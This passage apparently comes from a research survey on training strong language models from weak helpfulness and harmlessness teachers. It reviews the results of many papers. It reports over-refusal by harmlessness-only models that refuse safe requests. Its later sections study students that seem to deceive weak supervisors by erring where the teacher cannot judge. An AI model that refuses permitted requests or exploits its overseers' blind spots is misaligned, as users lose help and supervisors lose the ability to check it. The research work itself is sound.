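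Giving a pair a low weight makes sense when the teachers are unsure about it. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compared hard labels with soft ones, which record how strongly a judge prefers an answer, after reversing some of the labels at random. With 10% reversed, the student trained on soft labels beat a reference model in 84.3% of comparisons, against 83.0% for DPO with hard labels. With 30% reversed, the figures were 81.1% and 79.6%. The gains are small but consistent. However, the researchers introduced the errors themselves, so every reversed pair had a correct label. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates whether each pair is correctly labelled, reversed or a tie, but it has no category for a pair with two opposite labels that are both correct.

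When teachers disagree about values, their confidence is a poor measure of how much each concern matters. One teacher can have high confidence that an answer is slightly more useful, while another has only moderate confidence that the same answer could get someone hurt. Weighting by confidence alone favours the first teacher.

### Putting harmlessness first

A designer can instead let the harmlessness teacher decide disputed pairs. In the lock example, B then wins no matter how strongly the helpfulness teacher prefers A. This makes the value choice explicit and prevents a large number of helpfulness labels from outweighing a serious objection.

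Applied literally, the rule would make the student useless, because a harmlessness teacher that compares answers nearly always rates one at least slightly safer, even when both are fine. If it gives a pasta recipe a 0.49 probability of being safer than a refusal, because the recipe involves boiling water, the refusal wins. The teacher therefore needs a threshold. If it decides only when its probability is below 0.3 or above 0.7, B wins the lock pair and the helpfulness teacher decides the pasta pair. If it decides only below 0.1 or above 0.9, A wins the lock pair. The value choice is then where to set the threshold, which a developer can test on examples and publish.

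A better solution is to ask the harmlessness teacher whether each answer is safe, not just which of the two is safer. *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (2024) combines a safety label for each answer with a helpfulness comparison between the two, and builds a single ranking from them. Dai and colleagues' limit on harm has a similar purpose.

Giving the harmlessness teacher priority also means that the other teachers can't correct its mistakes on disputed pairs. If it objects to every mention of a lock, the student will refuse to help tenants with their locks. Having three harmlessness teachers vote before the rule applies would reduce such errors, provided they don't all make the same ones.

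### Asking a person

People can judge the pairs on which the teachers disagree. This puts human effort where it matters most, but there may be many such pairs. In the earlier example, specialists that were right 85% and 55% of the time disagreed on 46.5% of pairs. At that rate, people would have to judge more than 2,300 pairs in a set of 5,000 prompts with one pair each.

People also disagree with one another. If annotators are asked only which answer is better overall, each one weighs helpfulness against safety differently, and the pooled human labels have the same problem as the pooled teacher labels. Annotators need written instructions about when a risk is serious enough to outweigh the benefit. Weak-to-strong training is meant for tasks that people can't judge. On those tasks, people may still be able to state the priorities but not apply them to the answer.

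Using people to set the weights would usually be cheaper. They could judge a few hundred disputed pairs, and the designer could then choose the weight on helpfulness that best matches their judgments. If the designer averages probabilities, a preference for B in the lock pair implies a weight below 43%. Many such judgments would narrow the range, and a separate sample could show whether one weight works for both everyday and dangerous requests.

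### Filters that look for reliable labels

Two methods from 2026 try to find the trustworthy labels automatically by estimating whether each label is likely to be correct. The MACPO filter instead identifies the answer to which the student assigns the highest probability, while RAVEN and the evidential method adjust how much weight each teacher gets.

*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) used agreement for this purpose. The task was to predict whether switching off one gene changes the activity of another. The student was a process reward model, which scores each step of a written chain of reasoning, and it started from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Six sources labelled every step as correct or incorrect. Three were the same 32-billion-parameter model with different prompts. The other three were smaller models that tried to complete the reasoning from each step, and a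 step counted as correct if enough attempts reached the right final answer. All six judged the same question. Their labels were unreliable, but one of the teachers was much larger than the student, so this is not weak-to-strong training in the strict sense. The sources also had the correct final answers.

The method measures two kinds of agreement:

1. For each step, it calculates how far the six labels agree.
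2. It finds the 20 most similar steps in the dataset and calculates how far the labels on those steps agree, on average.
3. It sorts steps into four groups, according to whether each measure is high or low.
4. It selects training examples so that the four groups are as equally represented as possible. In separate tests, it ignores the labels from some groups.

Chan and colleagues tested the student by having it pick one of eight answers that a fixed model wrote to each question. On a type of cell absent from the training data, a student trained on 100,000 selected examples had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of about 64.5%. A student trained on all 351,000 examples scored 64.0%, or 62.0% with labels from only one source. Selection therefore removed more than two thirds of the training examples and hardly changed the score.

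Some disputed steps were useful. Training only on steps with high agreement on both measures gave about 64% with 62% of the labels. Adding steps where the teachers disagreed but the neighbouring steps had consistent labels improved the result on the new cell type, although those steps were much less useful alone. On a different biological benchmark, adding the group with low agreement on both measures raised the weighted F1 score from 87.8% to 90.1% in one version and from 86.1% to 90.2% in another. That benchmark has fewer than 300 validation and test questions, so the gains may amount to only about a dozen answers. Still, they suggest that some of the steps the filter rates as least reliable are hard but correctly labelled.

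This approach suits teachers who all answer the same question, because a scattered mistake stands out when the labels on similar examples are consistent. But the helpfulness and harmlessness teachers would disagree about the lock request and about its neighbours, such as requests about opening a car or a safe. The whole region would fall into the group with low agreement on both measures, which Chan and colleagues consider the main candidate for exclusion. A method that works well on gene data could therefore remove the prompts that teach a student to balance help and safety.

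In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) filter a single weak teacher's answers using its internal activations rather than agreement between teachers. Their theory is that a model's internal state often indicates whether its answer is right, even when the answer sounds confident. They train a small network on questions with known answers to predict, from the teacher's last hidden state, whether its answer is correct. The network scores the teacher's answers to new, unlabelled questions, and the student trains on the highest-scoring ones.

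For general-knowledge questions, the network learned from one multiple-choice benchmark and then filtered answers for five others. The table shows the average accuracy of two students. The teachers had about a billion parameters or fewer, with accuracies of 43.1% (OLMo2) and 52.6% (Qwen3).

| Training data for the student | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
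| Labels on which two weak teachers agree | 76.7% | 85.1% |
| Labels on which one teacher is most confident, given examples | 77.9% | 86.5% |
| Labels chosen by the trust function | **80.9%** | **87.1%** |
| Correct labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

The trust function did nearly as well as correct labels for both students. Keeping only the answers on which two teachers agreed helped the OLMo2 student but did slightly worse than a random choice for the Qwen3 student. Agreement between teachers therefore seems to be an unreliable sign of a useful label.

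On mathematics, students recovered 89% to 92% of the improvement that correct labels gave. On chess puzzles, the Qwen3-14B student scored 44.1%, compared with 39.9% when trained on correct labels, but the OLMo2-13B student scored only 41.5%, compared with 54.5%. The chess filter chose easier puzzles than a random sample would. When the researchers replaced the few wrong moves it had kept with the official solutions, the students did no better, so much of the benefit came from which examples the filter picked.

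The method needs labelled examples to learn from, and its filter worked less well when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. A harmlessness teacher would probably need its own filter, trained on harmlessness judgments, but noise in human preference labels would limit how well that filter could learn what counts as correct.

If several helpfulness teachers disagree, trust scores could show which one to believe about a particular pair, although Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave using several teachers to future work. If a helpfulness teacher disagrees with a harmlessness teacher, both could deserve high trust scores. A filter for each teacher would make it less likely that their disagreement over the lock request comes from a mistake. The designer would still have to decide whether the student should explain how to pick the lock, and selecting easy examples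 might remove the request before anyone noticed that a decision was needed.

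## Do combined specialists reach a better helpfulness–harmlessness frontier?

When a helpfulness teacher and a harmlessness teacher disagree, the developer has to decide how much each quality counts. The developer could make the same choice with a single teacher trained on both kinds of data. Specialists are therefore worth using only if their student is more helpful than the single teacher's student at the same level of safety, or safer at the same level of helpfulness.

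### How to recognise a real gain

Suppose a helpfulness specialist's student scores 70 for helpfulness and 50 for harmlessness, while a harmlessness specialist's student scores 50 and 70. A developer could deploy both students and flip a coin to decide which one answers each prompt. They would average 60 on both measures, and a weighted coin could reach any other point on the straight line between the two students' scores. A combined student that scores 60 on both measures therefore only matches the coin flip, while one that scores 64 on both is an improvement, a result no weighting of the coin can produce.

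A higher score on one axis can't show that combined specialists reach a better frontier. A student at (72, 46) is the most helpful of all, but it may just have traded harmlessness for helpfulness along the same frontier.

The average of the two scores works in this example only because the specialists mirror each other. If they scored (90, 50) and (50, 60), an even blend would average 62.5. A combined student at (80, 47) would average 63.5, although the helpfulness specialist beats it on both qualities. A student at (58, 62) would average only 60, yet it would be four points safer than the blend with the same helpfulness. Averaging also gives a point on each scale the same value.

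The combined student also has to beat the student of a single weak teacher trained on both kinds of data. If the single teacher's student scores (63, 63), using specialists added one point to each score, not the four points gained over the blend.

Researchers often compare whole frontiers by hypervolume, the area of all results that at least one model in a set matches or beats on both qualities. Measured from a reference point of (40, 40), the two mirrored specialists cover an area of 500. Adding the student at (60, 60) raises it to 600, even though a coin flip between the specialists does as well. Replacing that student with the one at (64, 64) raises it to 696. A 20% increase can therefore come from filling a gap between models. *UniARM* (2026), which also steers a model during decoding, reports a hypervolume 18.5% larger than PARM's. Its results are more evenly spread along the frontier,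 which may account for part of the increase.

### The missing experiment

A search of papers published up to early October 2026 found no study that trained a strong student from separate weak helpfulness and harmlessness teachers and compared its frontier with those of single-teacher students. MACPO's two scores come from different students, and all the teachers in Preference Delta Aggregation had the same objective.

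The closest work steers a strong model during decoding, as MPAW does. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* sets up a game in which each objective offers the language model incentives to choose certain tokens, up to a limit set by its reward score and the user's weight on it. Offering an incentive lowers an objective's own utility, so it has less reason to offer one when another objective already does so for the same tokens. The paper reports better trade-offs than earlier decoding methods and some success with weaker reward models guiding a stronger language model. But the strong model stays frozen, so these results don't show what a student would learn from the same specialists.

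Most studies that trained a model on both objectives gave their specialists full-strength supervision, from human labels or from reward models as large as the student.

### What a specialist loses on the other objective

In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (GAPO), Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model loses on one objective when it is trained only on the other. They trained a supervised fine-tuned Mistral 7B model with reinforcement learning on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. Two 7-billion-parameter reward models from the Safe RLHF project scored helpfulness and harmlessness, both during training and on the answers to about 8,200 test prompts. GAPO is their proposed method, and the three rows above it in the table are existing ways to train on both objectives.

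| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Share of answers that were harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only | **9.52** | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | **13.05** | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 | 79.8% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |

Each specialist did far worse on the other objective than the model it started from. The harmlessness specialist refused most prompts, yet its average score (2.92) was higher than the starting model's (2.06).

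These specialists are also a very weak baseline. A blend of the two with a helpfulness of 2.33 would have a harmlessness of about −1.1, compared with 1.78 for the model before any reinforcement learning. Comparing GAPO with the other methods that train on both objectives is more informative.

Small specialist reward models are just as one-sided. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families on the helpful half of HH-RLHF, the harmless half, or both. On XSTest, a benchmark that includes safe requests that sound dangerous, the models trained only on the harmless half preferred the refusal in 98.7% of pairs where the request deserved one, but preferred the answer in only 5.8% of pairs where the request deserved an answer. A student trained by such a teacher would probably refuse safe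 requests, such as a locked-out tenant's request for help.

Their results also contain the best argument for specialist weak teachers. Averaged over 17 helpfulness tasks, the helpfulness specialists were right 51.3% of the time and the models trained on both halves 50.3%, so mixing barely lowered accuracy. (Some tasks offer more than two answers, so chance is below 50%.) Mixing lowered accuracy much more on plainly dangerous requests. The harmlessness specialists preferred the refusal in 95.8% of those pairs, but the mixed models were right on only 43% of the pairs that at least one specialist had judged correctly. A weak generalist can therefore lose most of the safety judgment that a specialist of the same size has.

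### Combining specialists after they have trained

Rewarded soups trains a student for each objective and then averages the students' weights to keep both abilities. In the GAPO experiments, this did worse than training one model on a weighted sum of the two rewards at every balance that Li and colleagues plotted.

Liu (2025), in *PEO*, starts with the same average and then goes beyond it. The specialists train with DPO on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. If Δ_i is the change that training on objective i made to the starting weights θ_ref, the final weights are

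$$\theta=\theta_{\text{ref}}+\sum_i(\lambda_i+\phi_i)\,\Delta_i,\qquad \sum_i\lambda_i=1$$

With every φ_i at zero, this is an ordinary average of the specialists. With two specialists and every λ_i and φ_i at 0.5, the combined model receives both specialists' changes in full, and larger values exaggerate those changes. Liu chose the values by searching on 1,000 held-out prompts, so combining the specialists requires no more training.

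The experiments covered four base models and five sets of test prompts. The table shows results for two of the models on prompts from HH-RLHF. Liu used the same Safe RLHF reward models as the GAPO experiments. A lower harm score means a safer answer.

| Training | Llama 3 8B, helpfulness | Llama 3 8B, harm | Gemma 2B, helpfulness | Gemma 2B, harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 1.01 | −7.52 | 8.55 | −6.83 |
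| DPO on helpfulness | 5.74 | −7.57 | 8.16 | −6.44 |
| DPO on harmlessness | 3.10 | −10.66 | 7.81 | −7.18 |
| DPO on pairs where both labels agree | 4.59 | −8.87 | 8.08 | −6.46 |
| Average of the two specialists | 4.22 | −8.70 | 7.99 | −6.50 |
| PEO | **14.58** | **−11.44** | **13.06** | **−11.41** |

In the Llama results, the averaged model has a helpfulness of 4.22 and a harm score of −8.70. Choosing randomly between the two specialists, weighted to give the same helpfulness, would have a safer harm score of about −9.35. The student trained on pairs where both labels agree is almost exactly on the line between the specialists. Neither method improves on blending the specialists, but PEO does far better than both.

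The size of PEO's gain is a reason for caution. On Gemma, DPO for helpfulness made the model slightly *less* helpful, and DPO for harmlessness made it only slightly safer. It is odd that exaggerating these two changes produced a model that is much better on both qualities. One explanation is that the search found weights that the reward models score too highly. Of the four models, Liu tested Safe RLHF only on Llama 1. The safest Safe RLHF model was safer than PEO's on the HH-RLHF prompts, with a harm score of −15.03 against −12.67, but much less helpful, with a helpfulness score of 2.12 against 13.59.

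Keeping the specialists separate inside the model avoids a single compromise. Li, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, do this in four steps:

1. They subtract the original weights from each ready-made specialist and compress the difference into a LoRA adapter.
2. They merge the specialists to make an extra adapter for an intermediate balance, such as equal weight on both objectives.
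3. They train a small router, by reinforcement learning, that reads each input and decides how strongly to use each adapter in each part of the model. The adapters stay frozen.
4. When a user asks for a certain balance, the system uses the adapters and routers nearest to it.

The main tests of the HoE method used Llama 2 7B on seven pairs of objectives, including helpfulness and harmlessness on HH-RLHF. The paper's plots show a better frontier for HoE than for rewarded soups or the decoding method of Shi and colleagues in every test. The strongest competitor was Rewards-in-Context, which trains one model to follow reward targets written into its prompt. HoE was ahead of it in five of the seven tests, but Rewards-in-Context was slightly ahead at some balances of helpfulness and harmlessness.

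Its tabulated results are less encouraging. On HelpSteer2, a dataset that none of the models trained on, a Llama 3.1 8B version of HoE scored 2.36 when asked for helpfulness alone and 1.50 when asked for harmlessness alone. When asked for both, it scored 0.66, barely above the base model's 0.63 and below the 0.95 of PAD, a method that personalises answers during decoding. Each request received only one score, so the results don't show helpfulness and harmlessness separately. But they suggest that the experts did well at the ends of the frontier and poorly in the middle, where both qualities are needed.

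### Training one student on both signals

GAPO and OrthAlign act during training, when the student's updates for the two objectives interfere with each other.

GAPO computes a separate gradient for each objective, the direction in which a small change to the student's weights would raise that reward fastest. An older algorithm, MGDA, finds the shortest weighted average of the two gradients. Moving in that direction improves both rewards, unless no small step can. But MGDA improves both at the same rate, even if one has much more room to grow. GAPO divides each gradient by its length before combining them.

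Suppose the helpfulness gradient is (4, 0) and the harmlessness gradient is (0, 1). MGDA's update direction is about (0.24, 0.94), which raises each reward by about 0.94 per unit of step size. GAPO first shrinks the helpfulness gradient to (1, 0), so its direction is (0.5, 0.5). Helpfulness then rises by 2 per unit of step size and harmlessness by 0.5, so the objective with the steeper gradient improves faster.

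In the earlier table, GAPO beat MGDA by 0.14 on helpfulness and 1.98 on harmlessness, so almost all the gain was in harmlessness. GPT-4o also compared the models' answers with those of the starting model on 129 ordinary prompts and 83 designed to provoke harm. It rated this version of GAPO well above another that divides each gradient by the square of its length. The reward models had scored the two versions much more closely, so the apparent size of an advantage can depend on the judge.

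*OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains on one objective after another and stops later training from undoing earlier training. After training for harmlessness, it uses singular value decomposition to find the directions that hardly affect the harmlessness update. Helpfulness training can then change the weights only along those directions. The method chooses how many directions to allow by checking that the harmlessness reward would stay within a set tolerance.

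Lin and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Mistral models on harmlessness, then helpfulness, then truthfulness. The harmlessness data came from SafeRLHF, and the helpfulness and truthfulness data came from either UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2, two general preference datasets. Each cell shows the percentage of harmless replies to dangerous requests from AdvBench, followed by the helpfulness win rate on AlpacaEval.

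| Method | Llama 3, UltraFeedback | Llama 3, HelpSteer2 | Mistral, UltraFeedback | Mistral, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 52.7 / 70.9 | 51.9 / **72.9** | 27.1 / 72.9 | 39.2 / **73.2** |
| Rewarded soups | 56.2 / 60.0 | 56.9 / 61.2 | 34.2 / 71.9 | 54.0 / 59.8 |
| SPO | 58.4 / 71.1 | 66.2 / 68.2 | 68.1 / **75.5** | 84.0 / 65.2 |
| RSDPO | 80.6 / **71.9** | 75.6 / 70.8 | 71.9 / 73.2 | 66.3 / 69.0 |
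| Knots | 82.3 / 63.7 | 87.1 / 59.6 | 64.5 / 72.8 | 75.3 / 61.7 |
| OrthAlign | **87.3** / 71.6 | **91.3** / 68.8 | **78.0** / **75.5** | **88.1** / 67.1 |

OrthAlign was the safest method in all four columns of the table, but on HelpSteer2 plain DPO was 4 to 6 points more helpful. The table has no pure harmlessness specialist for the blend test, but suppose one gave a harmless reply to every dangerous request. For a blend of that specialist and the DPO model to match OrthAlign on Llama 3 and HelpSteer2, the specialist would also have to win about 68% of the helpfulness comparisons. No model that refuses most prompts could do that, so OrthAlign's result is probably a real gain.

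A simpler test gave a similar result. Lin and colleagues trained a model on only helpfulness and harmlessness, using DPO with and without their restriction on the same data. Adding the restriction raised the harmless rate from 71.2% to 93.8% and the helpful win rate from 60.2% to 65.7%. However, AdvBench doesn't penalise a model for refusing borderline requests, and AlpacaEval contains few of them, so the gain may not extend to requests like the tenant's.

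### Why the rankings differ between papers

A method's relative performance can vary between papers. Li, Du and colleagues treat reinforcement learning on a weighted sum of rewards as the theoretical upper bound for HoE. In the GAPO experiments, a version of GAPO that accepts user weights outperformed this method when the weights were balanced, but did slightly worse when they strongly favoured one objective.

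Safe RLHF barely improved harmlessness in the GAPO experiments. Li, Zhang and colleagues suspect that their starting model was already so close to the method's limit on harm that the method stopped training it to be safer. In Liu's experiments, Safe RLHF produced the safest Llama 1 model on the HH-RLHF prompts, but not on the other four sets.

Even within the OrthAlign table, the best baseline changes with the data. By average score over all three objectives, RSDPO is strongest for Llama 3 on UltraFeedback, but Knots is strongest on HelpSteer2. A developer would need to repeat the comparison with their own student.

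Merging adapters worked well in Preference Delta Aggregation but poorly here, possibly because the objectives differ. The adapters in that study all pushed the student towards correct answers, whereas helpfulness and harmlessness adapters partly push in opposite directions, so averaging them weakens both.

### What should survive weaker teachers

Weak teachers trained on a single objective should still be one-sided, since even Tanwar and Atanasova's tiny reward models were. The case for separate judges may be stronger when the teachers are weak. In experiments by Bai and colleagues, giving safety extra weight reduced a small model's helpfulness accuracy much more than a large one's. Tanwar and Atanasova offer a possible mechanism. Nearly half of the neurons they linked to each objective were shared, and copying those neurons' activity from a helpfulness specialist or a harmlessness specialist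 pushed the mixed model in opposite directions. They studied only small models, so it isn't clear how much of this interference disappears in larger ones.

GAPO's arithmetic and OrthAlign's restriction should also carry over to weak teachers, because neither depends on who produced the labels. But both would preserve a weak teacher's mistakes just as effectively. If a weak harmlessness teacher marks any mention of a lock as harmful, OrthAlign would protect that mistake from the helpfulness training that might have corrected it. Protecting the first objective is mostly a benefit when supervision is strong, but with weak teachers it would make sense to train on the more reliable one first and restrict later training less.

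Extrapolation is the riskiest to carry over. Suppose a specialist's change contains a useful part and a bias toward long answers learned from its teacher. Multiplying the change by three triples both. Random errors in the labels would matter less, because they tend to cancel during training, but a systematic bias would grow with φ_i.

The HoE experiments come closest to testing weak specialists. On HH-RLHF, the helpfulness and harmlessness reward models were both versions of GPT-2 Large, which has fewer than a billion parameters, while the student had 7 billion. These teachers were weak by size, though each had learned from human labels and was right nearly 80% of the time. They also scored the results, so the frontier shows that the student did well by their standards, and a stronger judge might have produced a different frontier. GPT-4 compared the Llama 3.1 models on other datasets and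 broadly agreed with the reward models' ranking, but Li, Du and colleagues reported its judgments as one average over helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, which can't show a frontier gain. The experiments also didn't include a student trained by a single small reward model that had learned both objectives.

Liu lists weak-to-strong generalization as future work, but only proposes searching for the extrapolation weights on a small model and reusing them on a larger one, so that the search would use less compute. The specialists would still learn from strong labels, so even a successful transfer wouldn't show whether weak teachers can produce changes worth extrapolating.

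## Can a student satisfy its weak teachers and still be unsafe?

A student can satisfy its weak teachers and still be unsafe on requests that they can't judge. This risk is inherent in weak-to-strong training, because a stronger student will meet requests that it understands and its teachers don't. In the HoE experiments, the small reward models that trained the student also scored its answers, so the scores could miss this kind of failure.

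### Errors in the teacher's blind spot

Yang and colleagues looked for such failures by having small models such as GPT-2 teach larger ones to be harmless. They compared three conditions:

- With no conflict, the student trained only on a weak teacher's labels for 4,000 harmlessness pairs.
- With explicit conflict, the student trained on the same labels, but an extra loss term pushed it further towards the harmful answer whenever it already preferred that answer.
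- With implicit conflict, the student trained on the weak teacher's harmlessness labels and on 4,000 helpfulness pairs with human labels.

The explicit condition let the researchers control how strong the conflict was, although nobody would deliberately reward harm in practice. The implicit condition resembles having two specialists.

Adding a conflict makes the student lose some test pairs, meaning that it gets them wrong after getting them right in the no-conflict condition. To find out where the losses fell, Yang and colleagues needed to know what each model could judge. The weak teacher had trained on correct labels, and they trained a copy of the strong model the same way. They counted a model as knowing a pair if it gave the harmless answer a probability of at least 0.75. The teacher's blind spot is then the set of pairs that the strong copy knows and the teacher doesn't. Their measure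 is

$$\text{deception score}=\frac{\text{lost pairs in the blind spot}}{\text{all lost pairs}}$$

If the conflict makes the student misjudge 100 pairs it would otherwise get right, and 40 of them are in the blind spot, the score is 0.4. Yang and colleagues argue that the score should be close to zero, because the strong model can judge the blind-spot pairs and its supervisor could not check them.

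When the students were reward models, nearly all the scores were around 0.2 or higher in both conflict conditions. Some were above 0.5, especially when the teacher was the smallest GPT-2 model. The score rose as the student got stronger and fell as the teacher got stronger. The same pattern held when the students trained with DPO or with SimPO, a related method that needs no reference model, and for Llama 3 students with up to 70 billion parameters. A small preliminary test found similar errors when the target was honesty about unanswerable questions. Each result comes from a single run.

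### Is it deception?

Yang and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more prone to deceive their teachers, and suggest that students can roughly perceive what a teacher does and doesn't know. But the score only measures where the errors fall. If 40% of the pairs a student first got right are in the teacher's blind spot, and the student starts getting some of those pairs wrong at random, it would score about 0.4 without perceiving anything about what the teacher knows.

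They checked part of this objection with GPT-2 XL as the teacher. As the students got stronger, the deception score grew faster than the blind spot, particularly with explicit conflict, so the size of the blind spot doesn't explain the whole trend. But another ordinary explanation is that a teacher's labels are least reliable in its own blind spot, so the student learns those pairs poorly and a small push is enough to reverse its judgment.

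One of their examples fits this explanation well. A user asks how to steal electricity from a utility company, and the student has to choose between a list of methods and an answer about legal help with energy costs. The models gave the harmless answer these probabilities:

| Model | Probability of the harmless answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, the weak teacher | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B trained on correct labels | 0.99 |
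| Mistral 7B taught by GPT-2, no conflict | 0.53 |
| Mistral 7B taught by GPT-2, implicit conflict | 0.30 |

The teacher would have labelled this pair the wrong way round. The student trained on its labels was barely right before it saw any helpfulness data, and training on that data made it wrong. A different copy of Mistral, trained on correct labels, gave the correct answer with high confidence. This example therefore doesn't require the student to have information its teacher lacks.

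Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern without any conflict when they compared students of weak teachers with students trained on correct labels. They acknowledge that this comparison can't separate deception from bad labels. The student prefers the instructions for theft in either case, but the cause matters for choosing a remedy, since better labels would correct a student that had merely learned too little.

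The score is also a proportion, so it can mislead a developer who compares two training methods. If one method loses 10 pairs and 5 are in the blind spot, it scores 0.5. If another loses 200 pairs and 60 are in the blind spot, it scores 0.3 but makes twelve times as many errors that the teacher would miss.

### Remedies for the blind spot

Yang and colleagues first tried training the student only on correct labels in which the teacher had at least 75% confidence. This did not reduce the deception score in the implicit condition. They suspect a deeper mechanism, but the filter may have failed for a simpler reason. It removes nearly every example from the blind spot along with the teacher's wrong labels, so the student still learns nothing about those cases.

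Another test used CW-PO's confidence weights, but these had only a limited effect on the score, perhaps because they discount the blind spot too.

The most effective remedy was bootstrapping, in which the weak teacher trains a model of intermediate size, which then trains the strong student. Only the last step used the helpfulness data. With Mistral 7B as the student, every intermediate model lowered the deception score and raised accuracy, though much of the problem remained. The intermediate model probably helps because it can judge some pairs that the original teacher can't.

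A helpfulness specialist does not help in this way. It can't judge the harm in the electricity request any better than the harmlessness teacher can, and its labels favor the more compliant answer. Adding it could therefore make the student less safe in the cases that the harmlessness teacher can't supervise. Giving harmlessness priority offers little protection, because the harmlessness teacher has to detect the harm first. With the thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 suggested earlier, a harmlessness teacher at 0.43 would abstain, and the helpfulness teacher's label would determine whether the student is trained to explain the theft.

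A second *harmlessness* teacher would shrink the blind spot if it correctly judged cases that the first got wrong, but would do almost nothing if it made the same errors. Yang and colleagues always used one weak teacher, so their experiments don't show how much of the blind spot a second one would cover.

### Teachers trained in different ways

Two teachers may have different blind spots just because they were trained differently. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama teachers and students trained either by supervised fine-tuning on preferred answers or by reinforcement learning with a reward model.

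One measure is the share of the student's errors in which the student was confidently wrong (it gave the right answer a probability below 0.25) and the teacher was unsure (it gave the right answer a probability between 0.25 and 0.75). Computing this requires human labels on a held-out set but, unlike the deception score, does not require a strong model trained on correct labels or a conflict between objectives.

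| Teacher's training | Student's training | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Supervised | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Supervised | Reinforcement learning | 1.9% | **16.2%** |
| Reinforcement learning | Supervised | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | **45.7%** | 7.3% |

Students trained by reinforcement learning made far more of these errors. For those students, the more dangerous teacher on PKU-SafeRLHF was the one trained by reinforcement learning, but on HH-RLHF it was the supervised one. Osooli and colleagues conclude that a teacher's training changes where its blind spots are, and that neither method is safer in general. Their finding is a reason to try combining a teacher of each kind, which they did not do.

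They also looked for a warning sign and found that the spread of the student's confidence across pairs had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the blind-spot measure over the eight settings, and 0.89 without the most extreme one. Part of this correlation is built in, because a student whose probabilities all lie between 0.3 and 0.7 has a small spread and, by definition, can never be confidently wrong.

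The definition of "unsure" is also broad. Osooli and colleagues compute confidence from the average log-probability per token, so a teacher reaches 0.75 only if the tokens of the better answer are typically three times as probable as those of the worse one. Many pairs that the teacher ranks correctly may therefore fall in its blind spot. The researchers call their results exploratory, which seems right for eight settings and one family of models.

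### Students that learn one dataset

A teacher and student can also share a limitation that comes from their data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others meant to measure the same quality. For helpfulness, they used the helpful half of HH-RLHF and two general preference datasets, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback. For harmlessness, they used the harmless half of HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL, a dataset based on several criteria for responsible AI. The weak teachers had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and the students had 8 billion. They averaged each result over three runs.

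The table gives accuracy for some of the Llama models. The last two columns are for strong models trained on correct labels, either from the student's own dataset or from the dataset used in the test.

| Trained on | Tested on | Weak teacher | Plain student | Correct labels, same training data | Correct labels, test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | 74.0% | 75.7% | 79.3% | 79.3% |
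| HelpSteer3 | HH helpful | 53.0% | 54.4% | 61.0% | 72.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | 85.9% | 90.8% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | HH harmless | 61.6% | 64.2% | 64.9% | 72.5% |
| HH harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.8% | 92.7% | 92.6% | 89.3% |

A student that seemed competent on HelpSteer3 was barely better than chance on the helpful half of HH-RLHF. The student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF dropped from 90.8% accuracy on that dataset to 64.2% on the harmless half of HH-RLHF. Part of that drop is because the test is harder, since even a strong model trained on correct labels from the harmless half reached only 72.5%. When transfer was tested in the opposite direction, accuracy rose on the unfamiliar dataset, so a raw change in accuracy is a poor measure of transfer.

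Le and colleagues therefore compared each student with a strong model trained on correct labels from the test dataset. Plain students were 1.01 points behind it on their own dataset and an average of 6.37 points behind across 24 transfers to another dataset. Most of the larger gap came from the change of dataset, because a strong model trained on correct labels from the student's dataset was still 5.22 points behind. The weak labels account for the other 1.15 points. The plain student beat its weak teacher in 22 of the 24 transfers and matched it in the other two. The students' advantage over their teachers thus tended to carry over, but neither teacher nor student had learned a version of helpfulness or harmlessness that covered the other datasets.

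Le and colleagues suspected that training on weak labels pulls the strong model's internal representations towards the quirks of one dataset. Their regularizer, ANCHOR, adds a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the pretrained model:

$$\text{loss}=\text{loss}_{\text{weak labels}}+\lambda\sum_{y}\frac{1}{|y|\,d}\sum_{t}\big\lVert H_t(y)-H_t^{\text{ref}}(y)\big\rVert^2$$

The outer sum runs over the two answers in a pair. H_t(y) is the student's final-layer activation at token t of answer y, H^ref is the same activation in the frozen copy, |y| is the number of tokens in y, and d is the number of values in each activation. With λ at 0.0001, the student could still adapt to the new task. Stronger penalties generally gave worse results. The method added about 14% to training time.

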